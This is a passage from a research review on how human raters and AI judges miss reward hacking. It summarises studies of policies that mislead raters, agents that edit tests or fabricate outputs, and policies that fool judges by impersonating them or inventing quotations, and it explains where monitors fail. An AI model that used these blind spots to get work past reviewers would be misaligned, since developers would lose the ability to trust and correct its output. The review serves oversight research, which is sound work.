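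The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Raters who could not follow the logic relied on tests, and the policy had been trained to pass simple tests. Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that a program that passes two easy tests will usually pass a third. This is the study's clearest case of recognition failure, because raters had the whole program, could run it, and still approved it.

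In its misleading arguments, the trained policy invented quotations and statistics, or picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer. The untrained policy also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Training made the arguments for wrong answers more consistent, which removed a clue that raters had used.

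Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. A similar detector had scored 99.3% on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared (guessing scores 50%). On the RLHF-trained model, their detector did little better than guessing. A method that catches deliberately planted deception may therefore miss misleading work that arises by accident.

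### When the reward is correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether any reinforcement learning would make a policy's work harder to judge by training policies with a correct reward, given only for the right answer or for a program that passed every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the wrong-acceptance rate increased much less than in the original experiment. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused most of the damage. On reading questions, the policy had learned to pick better answers but not to argue for them, and raters often chose "unsure".

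Even a correct reward can leave a model's work unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right.

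Kirchner and colleagues showed 75 hired raters a model's solutions from different stages of its training. The raters had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably judge solutions from the start of training, but became slower and less accurate on later ones. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a post about the study, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was worst on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a reviewer is most needed.

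The two studies measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about what a correct reward does. Wen and colleagues mainly asked whether wrong work became more convincing. Kirchner and colleagues counted raters' mistakes in both directions, including correct solutions that raters rejected because they couldn't follow them. A correct reward gives a policy no incentive to be either persuasive or clear. Unclear work is a problem for someone reviewing training data even when it is honest, because an exploit is easier to miss when all the transcripts are hard to read.

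### Training for checkability

Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the policy, which they call the *prover*, for solutions that a weaker model, the *verifier*, could check. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The researchers use this ratio to measure the capability gap.

Training proceeds in rounds. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then practises two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, incorrect ones that do. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch. The reward is

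R = V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution's correctness fits the role
R = −V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not fit
R = −1 if V′ ≤ 0

A wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average therefore receives a reward of 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful one. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the prover has to find new ways to fool it.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one from a later round, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. They need 2.875 gallons, so they should buy three, but the solution gives the result of the division as 3.25 and has them buy four. Almost everything else in the solution is sound. A rater could catch the error by redoing the division, but nothing in the text marks that step as suspect.

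After several rounds, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those from the start of training. The prover had become much better at the problems, though it improved only half as much as one rewarded for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the *legibility tax*.

The results depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak, unreadable solutions. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate but hard-to-read solutions and did not become more robust from round to round. Between these extremes, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. After the first round, no attack beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps,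 while some attacks still worked on verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size until the fifth round. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings may explain the failures at the two extremes.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also fool people is weaker. The paper's abstract states that human accuracy on them falls during training, but this result comes from a pilot with only ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the results, and fatigue alone could produce such a decline. The main study, which avoided this problem, tested only helpful solutions.

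The method also needs known answers, which a developer won't have for an exploit that nobody has recognised. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a checkable form. The solutions became easier to read and stayed as accurate, but the paper leaves tests with human reviewers to future work.

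### Time limits and the skill of the raters

The reading raters had 3,700 words to read, which takes about a quarter of an hour at a normal speed, but they had only three minutes and used all of it. Many of them presumably approved a wrong answer because they never reached the sentence that disproved it, which is a coverage failure. The mathematics raters were told that they might not have time to read everything, and that they should then guess from what they had read. Neither result therefore measures the rate of recognition failure. The programming result comes closer, although raters used an average of 558 of the 600 seconds allowed, which suggests that time was short there too.

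The time limits don't explain why raters' accuracy fell, because raters had the same time before and after training. Short limits may have made the fall larger than it would be for an unhurried reviewer, but reviewers have also been hurried in practice, as the raters of the 2017 clips were.

The raters were probably also more capable than the policies. The known answers to the reading questions came from people working without a time limit, and most adults can do grade-school mathematics. Neither study measured how well its raters could solve the tasks themselves or compared more and less skilled raters. So reviewers' accuracy can suffer even when they are more capable than the policy. The experiments don't show how people would do against a more capable policy, because they put raters at a disadvantage mostly by limiting their time and tools. Unlike reviewers in later trials, none of the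 raters had an AI model to point out possible flaws.

### Maintainers who reject what the tests pass

Reviewers who know the work well can be much stricter than an automated grader. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that a project could merge without changes. *METR Research Update*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, lists problems with test coverage, formatting and code quality. The sample was small, and the 38% has a margin of error of plus or minus 19 percentage points.

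In METR's 2026 study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Nearly all of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

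The maintainers rejected some patches for their style, but others because they broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. They found these faults even though they couldn't run the usual tests and METR had told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. This is good evidence that a knowledgeable person can see defects that tests miss.

The METR study is weaker evidence that such reviewers rarely miss an exploit. The maintainers rejected a third of the human patches that the projects had once merged, and reviewers that strict will catch some bad work through strictness alone. METR had no independent check on the patches they accepted, so it is unknown how often they accepted a bad one. The models also had not been trained on these maintainers' approval, and such training could have favoured whatever faults the maintainers miss. The newest model in the study was Claude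 Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR notes that later models might perform differently.

### Contractors looking for exploits

The raters in these studies judged answers, solutions and patches. Reviewers of training environments also have to decide whether a task can be exploited and whether its grader would notice. A small test of this kind of review accompanied experiments on whether models fine-tuned on low-harm reward hacking go on to do more harmful things. The researchers needed written scenarios in which an AI assistant either could or could not cheat to get a higher reward. A language model wrote the scenarios and, for each one, three short Python programs that classified the assistant's response. Another AI check screened the results.

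The researchers then picked 50 scenarios at random and divided them between two independent contractors, who listed every exploit they could find and looked for mistakes in the programs. All 25 scenarios meant to allow an exploit did. Of the 25 meant to be safe, the contractors judged 17 safe and five ambiguous, and found a workable exploit in the remaining three.

The checker programs did worse. In seven of the 50 scenarios, at least one program had a major mistake, meaning it would misjudge responses an assistant might plausibly give. For example, a program might count any report as part of an exploit without checking what the assistant had put in it. Another 30 scenarios had only minor mistakes, which affected unusual responses. Counting both the exploit labels and the major mistakes, 38 of the 50 scenarios were reliable. The contractors also disagreed with the model about harm. In scenarios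 meant to be very minor, they rated the worst clear exploit 2.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (very minor) to 5 (very serious).

Two contractors with written instructions and some feedback on their first five examples found faults that automated screening had missed. Their job was easier than reading an unfamiliar transcript, because each scenario described the reward and the available actions, and the programs they were checking spelled out the intended exploit. The researchers didn't test the contractors with planted exploits, and the two contractors checked different scenarios, so exploits that either one missed could have gone unnoticed. Three is therefore the minimum number of exploitable scenarios. The same uncertainty applies to the human labels that researchers use to validate benchmarks of AI reviewers.

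## Experiments with AI reviewers reading records of finished work

AI models do nearly all of the reading in a training run, so their miss rates matter more than people's. To measure miss rates, researchers give an AI judge finished transcripts, some with exploits and some without, and compare its verdicts with reference labels. Researchers usually call the model that did the work an *agent*, because in most of these tests it is not being trained. The results therefore show how judges perform before training has reinforced the exploits they miss.

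### Invented transcripts with known exploits

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts in which an AI agent does software work for a user. Of these, 268 contain exploits and 249 are honest. Claude Opus 4.5 invented all the transcripts from a list of 54 kinds of exploit, with instructions to keep the cheating subtle and let it emerge gradually. A typical transcript has 26 messages.

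Three software engineers then independently recorded whether each transcript was realistic, whether it contained an exploit and, if so, which kind. They accepted about 81% of the samples, and the researchers dropped the rest. On whether there was an exploit, their labels had a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.78. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

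The six models acting as judges were given a short description of reward hacking with a few examples, but not the list of 54 kinds of hack. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

These scores are not the share of exploits that GPT-5.2 caught, although the paper sometimes describes them that way. If P is the share of a judge's flags that are right and R is the share of exploits that it flags, its F1 score for exploits is

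F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The reported figure is a *macro* F1, which normally means the average of this score and the equivalent score for honest transcripts. On a set with TRACE's mix, a judge that passed everything would get about 33%, and one that tossed a coin would get about 50%. So 45% is a very poor result, probably due mostly to missed exploits. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest transcript but passed most of the exploits, including some of the kinds it had written.

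Comparison helped every judge. The biggest gain came from reading five transcripts together instead of one, and going from five to ten added little. Judges were also better at identifying the kind of exploit when most of the transcripts in the batch were honest. This supports Xiaomi's practice of grading all the attempts at a task side by side, but it also suggests that comparison helps least once an exploit has spread to most of the attempts. (The match with training is loose, because TRACE's batches mix unrelated projects, while a training group contains attempts at a single task.)

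### Exploits that depend on meaning

Deshpande and colleagues distinguish *syntactic* exploits, which are visible in the form of the code or the tests, from *semantic* ones, which depend on what the user wanted. An agent that replaces a test's check with a statement that is always true has used a syntactic exploit. A judge can recognise it from the edit without knowing what the program is for.

In a semantic exploit, an agent might pad its code with long but empty documentation to raise a quality score. Documentation is normally good, so the judge has to work out whether these comments are informative. The bug fix copied from a project's history is hard to judge for the same reason.

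Judges scored roughly 60–95% on the syntactic categories and 0–40% on the semantic ones. These scores measure whether a judge described the right kind of exploit after detecting one, so they don't directly show that judges miss more semantic exploits. Vague categories may also explain some of the gap, since the engineers rejected more samples in subjective categories such as needlessly complex code.

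The researchers also read 34 transcripts per judge by hand, and the exploits they found the judges had missed fit the semantic explanation better. Judges often passed an exploit because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. They also tended to trust an agent that was open about its inefficient code or excessive use of tools. They treated degenerate solutions as poor engineering rather than cheating, even when the researchers reran the test with a more directed prompt. The evidence was in the transcript each time, so these are recognition failures, although one could reasonably agree with the judges that bad code is not a hack.

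### Short problems and large repositories

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) labels exploits without anyone having to recognise them. It takes existing coding tasks and changes the tests to contradict the task description. If the correct answer is 2, for example, the altered test accepts only 3. The agents had instructions to follow the description over the tests, so any agent that passed the tests had broken its instructions.

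Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 then looked for cheating in the passing transcripts. They caught 86–89% of it on short contest problems. With the same prompt, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65% on tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing large software projects.

One of the missed cases came from Django, a widely used web framework. The agent had to stop the program from relying on two outdated names for database settings, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent first wrote the correct version. When the test failed, the agent reversed the priority and justified this as backward compatibility. Opus 4, the judge, had the description and could see the reversal but didn't connect the two. It accepted the explanation because the final code supported both names.

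Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, reported even better results on short problems. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems in folders where they could write the expected answers into their programs or edit the tests. The tests matched the problem description for 145 problems, and the other nine were ambiguous, for instance because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. Across 290 runs by two agents on the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 as judge missed no known exploits and raised one false alarm.

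This result is based on very few exploits. Gabor and colleagues confirmed 12 across all 308 runs, and their reported rates imply that only about four were on unambiguous problems. A judge that misses 30% of exploits would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. The researchers reviewed by hand the runs that a judge or another automatic check had flagged, but only spot-checked the rest and assumed they contained no exploits.

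On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two exploits. In both, the agent had written incorrect code to satisfy an incorrect test. GPT-5 saw the problem and the final program but not the tests, so the code looked like an honest mistake. These were coverage failures, and showing GPT-5 the tests might have prevented them.

Large projects could be harder to judge for several reasons. A judge can check a contest solution against an exact specification of the required output, but a request to repair a large project omits many details, and an odd change may have a legitimate reason in another file. The judge also has more to read, and may overlook evidence it would have understood had it noticed.

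The difference between syntax and meaning doesn't fully explain the gap. On one version of the large-project tasks, the Claude and Qwen agents did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests, which a judge can easily see. But the tests were wrong, so an edit could look like a correction. Gabor and colleagues point out that correcting a faulty test is arguably good behaviour when nobody has forbidden it. Here it was forbidden, so the judge had to notice the edit and take the ban into account.

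For training environments built from old bug fixes, the results on large projects are the better guide. A judge that misses one exploit in eight on contest problems could miss a much larger share on large projects. False alarms are harder to estimate, because when Zhong and colleagues read some of the transcripts that the judges had flagged on the original, solvable tasks, most contained real cheating.

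### Larger agents and smaller judges

The detection rates in *ImpossibleBench* combine results for agents ranging from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, so they can't show whether more capable agents are harder to catch. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, using Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters as both judges and agents. Of the 16 possible pairs, the judge was smaller than the agent in six, larger in six and the same size in four. Parameter count is a crude measure of the capability gap, but it usually tracks skill within one model family.

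The cases involved deception rather than reward hacking, as there was no score to exploit. Each agent had to read a file and produce something from it, such as a summary or a table. In half the runs, the researchers broke the reading tool or made it return irrelevant text. An agent that then invented an answer without mentioning the problem counted as deceptive. The judge's job was still similar to that of a reviewer of training data, because the judge had to notice that a polished result could not have come from the work in the record.

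Each size of agent had 200 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts, so guessing would score 50%. Ordinary judges scored 78–85% on the 7-billion-parameter agent's transcripts and 62–71% on the 72-billion-parameter agent's. Smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger agents' more convincing fake files and more coherent stories.

The capability gap can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge, and it is far more capable than any of these agents. With a plain prompt, its accuracy fell from 71% on the smallest Qwen agent to 63% on the largest, so larger agents' fabrications seem harder to detect even for a much more capable judge. Claude also did no better than the Qwen judges on the smallest agent, which is surprising if a judge's general skill matters much here. On the paper's other two benchmarks,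 which test for unsafe behaviour and broken constraints, Claude's accuracy was also lower on the largest Qwen agent than on the smallest, but only by about five and two points. On one of these benchmarks, its accuracy was highest for an agent of intermediate size.

Small judges did much better with a different method. Instead of asking whether an agent was honest, *FormalJudge* asks a model up to 15 simple questions about the transcript. Did a tool report an error? Did the agent give a substantive answer? Did it tell the user about any problem? A program then combines the answers by fixed logical rules. One rule is

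deceptive = tool error AND substantive answer AND NOT disclosed

In one transcript, the agent had to summarise a confidential briefing on media ethics. The tool failed to open the file, and the agent wrote a fluent policy memo anyway. A plain judge and a judge told to reason step by step both passed the memo as honest. Asking the three questions immediately shows that the memo was not based on the briefing.

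With this method, accuracy stayed at 91–96% for every size of agent, and even the smallest judge scored above 90% when judging the largest agent. The paper attributes these results to the formal proof software that applies the rules. But the rule for the media briefing is a single line of logic that any programmer could write, so asking the right questions probably accounts for much of the benefit.

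Those questions came from people who knew what kinds of deception the benchmark contained. A fabrication that fits none of the rules would pass no matter how large the judge was. The instruction that helped monitors spot a misplaced blood group had the same limitation.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A weaker judge can also benefit from a fuller record. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, had GPT-4o look for reward hacking by a more capable OpenAI reasoning model in coding environments. GPT-4o was much more effective when it could read the agent's written reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs. An agent's action may look like routine maintenance even though the agent wrote beforehand that it wanted to get past the tests. Access to the reasoning therefore raises the limit on how well any reviewer can do.

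An agent's own account can also mislead a judge. The Django agent's remarks about backward compatibility led Opus 4 to pass its work, and TRACE's judges were too lenient with agents that openly admitted their shortcuts. Later reports warn that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

### Who checks the answer key

All of these detection rates depend on the reference labels. An exploit entered TRACE only if it belonged to one of the 54 listed kinds, Claude wrote it, an automatic check rated it as detectable, and the engineers agreed that it was there, so an exploit that nobody could recognise would have been left out. In *EvilGenie*, an exploit that got past every automatic check would most likely have counted as honest work.

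The published rates are therefore probably upper bounds on the share of all exploits, known and unknown, that a judge would catch. Suppose a judge catches 65 of the 100 exploits that a benchmark's makers know about, and three of another 30 that are in the supposedly honest transcripts. Its true detection rate is 68 out of 130, or 52%, but its published rate would be 65%, and the three extra catches would count as false alarms. For everyday exploits, the published rates could instead be too low, because TRACE deliberately leaves out obvious cheating.

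*ImpossibleBench* largely avoids this problem because its labels follow from how the tasks were made, but it covers only one kind of cheating. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to machine-learning work. An agent must build a model that makes predictions from a table of data, and gets a score on a public test set. In one task, rows from the same person or device appear in both the training data and the public test set, so the agent can look up part of an answer instead of predicting it. A model that relies on this shortcut does much worse on a hidden test set, which has no such overlap.

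Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs by seven agents and agreed on 93.6% of them. They had far more help than a reviewer facing a new exploit would have, because the prompt named the shortcut planted in each task and the evidence included the scores on the hidden test set.

Prasad and colleagues checked the judges against human annotations, mostly of cases they had chosen for their difficulty. After they removed unclear verdicts, 25 cases remained, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them. As they caution, this is not an estimate of overall accuracy, because the sample was deliberately hard. But it shows that two judges can agree with each other nearly all the time and still differ from people on the cases where review matters most.

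Even judges that knew the exploit sometimes disagreed about whether a run was reward hacking. In one task the labels were coin flips, so no model could be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new data without cheating. The GPT judge found reward hacking in 21.0% of these runs and the Claude judge in 11.7%, because they used different thresholds for separating luck from cheating. Someone still has to decide how large a difference is suspicious when there is an outside standard, such as a hidden test set.

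*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a reviewer far more capable than the model it reviewed. GPT-5.4 labelled the work of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on programming problems. Of the 173,561 transcripts released, GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 individually. A rule marked the rest as honest because their solutions had failed the visible tests and Qwen3-8B had left those tests unchanged.

An earlier round of labelling had missed 8,413 of the 34,273 positive labels in the final set, about a quarter, because it covered fewer transcripts. The final labels look reliable for the kinds of exploit that the researchers had defined. In an audit of 305 transcripts, people who did not know the labels agreed with 97.0% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of about 107,000 transcripts from an earlier pool. The human auditors had help from a language model, so their check was not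 fully independent.

Agreement was much higher in *HackTrace* than in *BaitBench* because the *HackTrace* auditors read a sample from across the test data instead of a selection of hard cases, the agent was weak, and most of the exploits on problems with editable tests involved changing those tests. It would be a mistake to expect 97% agreement when a frontier policy is doing something new.

Jiang and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on what counts as an exploit. Suppose an agent deletes one failing test but another test still fails. This transcript is negative if only successful exploits count, but positive if attempts count too. They trained automatic detectors with each kind of label and measured how often a transcript with a shortcut attempt got a higher suspicion score than a transcript of the same problem without one. Guessing would give 0.5. On problems with editable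 tests, detectors trained on attempts scored 0.962–0.998, while those trained on successes scored only 0.133–0.650. Some of the detectors trained on successes had in effect learned to treat a failed attempt as a sign of honesty.

The high scores measure agreement with labels that came mostly from GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 systematically misses some kind of exploit, the detector learns to miss it too, and this counts as correct on the test data.

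The most recent reviewers in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, which Prasad and colleagues used as a third judge. All three are older than the leading models of autumn 2026. Newer judges may well miss fewer of the same exploits, but newer agents will also do work that is harder to judge, so we can't assume the miss rates from these experiments still apply.

### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

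Adding judges from other companies helps little if they all miss the same exploits. On TRACE, the three best judges, from OpenAI, Google and Moonshot AI, agreed on 90.9% of verdicts (kappa 0.81). Three runs of the same judge agreed on 90.1% of verdicts on average (kappa 0.80). By this measure, switching to another company's model changed the verdicts no more than running the same model again.

Agreement between judges includes verdicts that are right, so it doesn't show how often they make the same mistake. The human check in *BaitBench* allows a rough estimate. Each judge differed from the human label in six of the 25 cases. The two judges agreed with each other in 23 cases, and the human disagreed with both in five of those, so five of each judge's six apparent mistakes were shared. If the mistakes were independent, one or two would have been shared. The sample is tiny, everyone tends to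 get hard cases wrong, and the human may sometimes have been wrong. Even so, disagreement with a second judge would have flagged only one of the first judge's six apparent mistakes.

Favouritism doesn't seem to be the cause. Prasad and colleagues found that the Claude and GPT judges were not significantly more lenient towards agents from their own families. GLM-5.2, which was not from the same family as any of the agents, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of the runs.

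The problem may also grow as models become more capable. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure relies mainly on questions with known answers, so the finding may not carry over to reviewing transcripts. If it does carry over, replacing two judges with two more capable ones would lower each judge's miss rate, but a larger share of the exploits that one judge misses would also get past the other.

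## Training experiments in which the reviewer's verdict is the reward

Unlike in tests on finished transcripts, each wrong acceptance in a training run changes what the policy does next. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, because researchers can compare every answer with a key that the policy never sees. The exploit is often just a wrong answer that the reviewer accepts.

### How training amplifies a judge's mistakes

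Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. A second model, which did not change during training, acted as the judge. It read each problem and solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, without an answer key or written working. The more strongly the judge favored yes, the higher the reward.

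In one pairing, the policy had 0.5 billion parameters and the judge had 3 billion. Early in training, about 24% of the policy's attempts were right. To count the judge's mistakes, Wang set the passing score so that 80% of right answers passed at the start. At that score, 26.5% of wrong answers also passed. Out of 100 attempts, about 19 of the 24 right ones and 20 of the 76 wrong ones would pass, so about half of the passing answers were wrong from the start.

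The policy makes eight attempts at each problem. Suppose all eight are wrong, but the judge passes two that look correct. Those two get above-average rewards, so the update makes similar solutions more likely. On the next problem the policy can't solve, perhaps three or four of its attempts look correct in the same way. The judge hasn't changed, so it passes them too, and the next update reinforces them. Training also reinforces right answers, but the policy produces none on a problem it can't solve. Between steps 101 and 150, the 3B judge passed 86% of this policy's wrong answers.

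Stronger judges also passed simple mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find the total. At step 57, a 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave the solution 0.82 out of 1, which was a pass.

The judge had all the information it needed, and a model of that size can almost certainly add three small numbers when asked to. It failed to use evidence it could see, as the monitors did when they missed a misplaced blood group, and more knowledge would not have helped.

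Wang also examined 220 answers that the judge had passed but an automatic check had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong approach to the problem in 127 of them, an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. An AI model classified the errors, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Wang's direction. The wrong answers that passed were no longer than the ones the judge rejected, and in most pairings they were shorter. A reviewer looking for signs of cheating would therefore have found only what looked like honest mistakes.

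### Judge quality and the capability gap

A judge might be easy to exploit because it is a poor judge, or because it is not far enough ahead of the policy. These explanations are hard to separate if each policy trains with only one judge, so Wang used a crossed design, with two policies and eight judges in 12 pairings. In all but one of them, the judge had at least as many parameters as the policy. Six of the pairings show the pattern:

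| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepts, start → step 150 | Wrong-acceptance rate, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
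| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

Accuracy and acceptance were measured on 200 problems that the policies did not train on. Average accuracy never rose more than four percentage points above its starting level in any pairing. With the 3B judge and the 0.5B policy, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell.

The judge may not account for all of the missing progress. When Wang repeated the training with a correct reward, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the 0.5B policy still had no detectable gain. That policy might not have learned much in 150 steps from any judge.

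The training curves could also mislead a developer. With the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy on its practice problems rose from 24% to 39% before falling again. Wang found that training had barely changed the policy's most probable answers. It had mainly reduced the randomness in how the policy sampled its practice answers, which at first had often made it miss problems that its most probable answer got right.

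How deeply a policy exploited its judge depended on the quality of the judge. Wang measured quality by *AUC*, the probability that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Depth is the average, over steps 101–150, of

h = (w − w₀) / (1 − w₀)

where w is the current wrong-acceptance rate and w₀ is the rate at the start. It is 0 if the judge is no worse than it was and 1 if the judge passes every wrong answer. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. Size was a poor guide across families, as depth was 0.37 for the Qwen 7B judge, 0.67 for a Llama 8B judge and 0.85 for the OLMo 7B judge with the same policy.

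To test the capability gap, Wang compared pairings chosen in advance. The gap was

gap = ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)] − ln[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]

where accuracy is the policy's at the start. The 3B judge led the 0.5B policy by 2.40 on this scale, while the 7B judge led the 1.5B policy by only 1.49. If the gap determined how quickly a judge fails, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long. Instead, h reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and after about 90 with the 7B judge, which is 3.5 times sooner. The exact ratio is shaky because the 7B judge's h levelled off slightly below 0.5, and one of its four runs never crossed that line. With a threshold of 0.3, the 3B judge failed 2.6 times sooner.

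This is a counterexample to the simplest version of the gap explanation, but 12 pairings of small models are not conclusive evidence. The gap formula contains the judge's AUC, so for a given policy, AUC and the gap rank the judges identically. The rankings can differ only because of differences between policies, and there were two policies. Across all 12 pairings, neither AUC nor the gap clearly correlated with the speed of exploitation. Each pairing had only two to four runs, and many pairings shared a judge or a policy. The formula also compares skill at judging with skill at solving, which aren't on the same scale.

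The experiment barely covers judges weaker than their policies. The only smaller judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the problems, while the 1.5B policy solved 61%, so the two were nearly equal. The smaller judge showed no sign of an additional effect from the gap between judge and policy, but it came from a different model family, and the judge used for comparison was already passing nearly everything.

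### When the policy overtakes its judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), make the rival claim that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems when it tried them itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

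The policy's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. The policy had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and the judge often accepted the policy's steps without checking them.

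To test a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster. But the policy was the same in both cases, so weakening the judge also widened the gap between them, and either the judge's weakness or the wider gap could explain the result. In the main run, exploitation grew as the policy pulled ahead of the judge, but it might also have grown simply because the policy had trained for more steps against the same judge. It is plausible that the gap drives exploitation, but testing this would require training several policies of different strengths, all stronger than the judge, against that one judge.

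Under either explanation, a developer would use a better judge, but if the gap matters, that judge may not stay good enough for the whole training run.

Kenton and colleagues tried to fix this by also training the same model as a critic. The critic reads the solution and argues that it is wrong, and then the judge votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not collapse afterwards, compared with 72.6% for training with the judge alone and 77.3% for training with a correct reward. But critics exploit judges too. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge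 unless developers restrict them.

### Which exploit a policy finds first

A list of a judge's blind spots doesn't show which one a policy will exploit. A blind spot earns nothing if the policy never produces an answer that falls into it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two factors in a measure called *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × w

A pattern in the model's responses is rewarded about N × p × w times per training step, where N is the number of responses in the step, p is the share of responses containing the pattern, and w is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 1.5 times per step (256 × 0.01 × 0.6). A pattern that appears in 3% and is accepted only 30% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The model should learn the second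 pattern first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

Lyu and colleagues ran tests with a 1.5B policy, seven judges and 14 response patterns, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Some judges accepted such responses even though they had the reference answer. Most people would see at once that a bracket is not a solution, so a reviewer's blind spots can be very different from ours.

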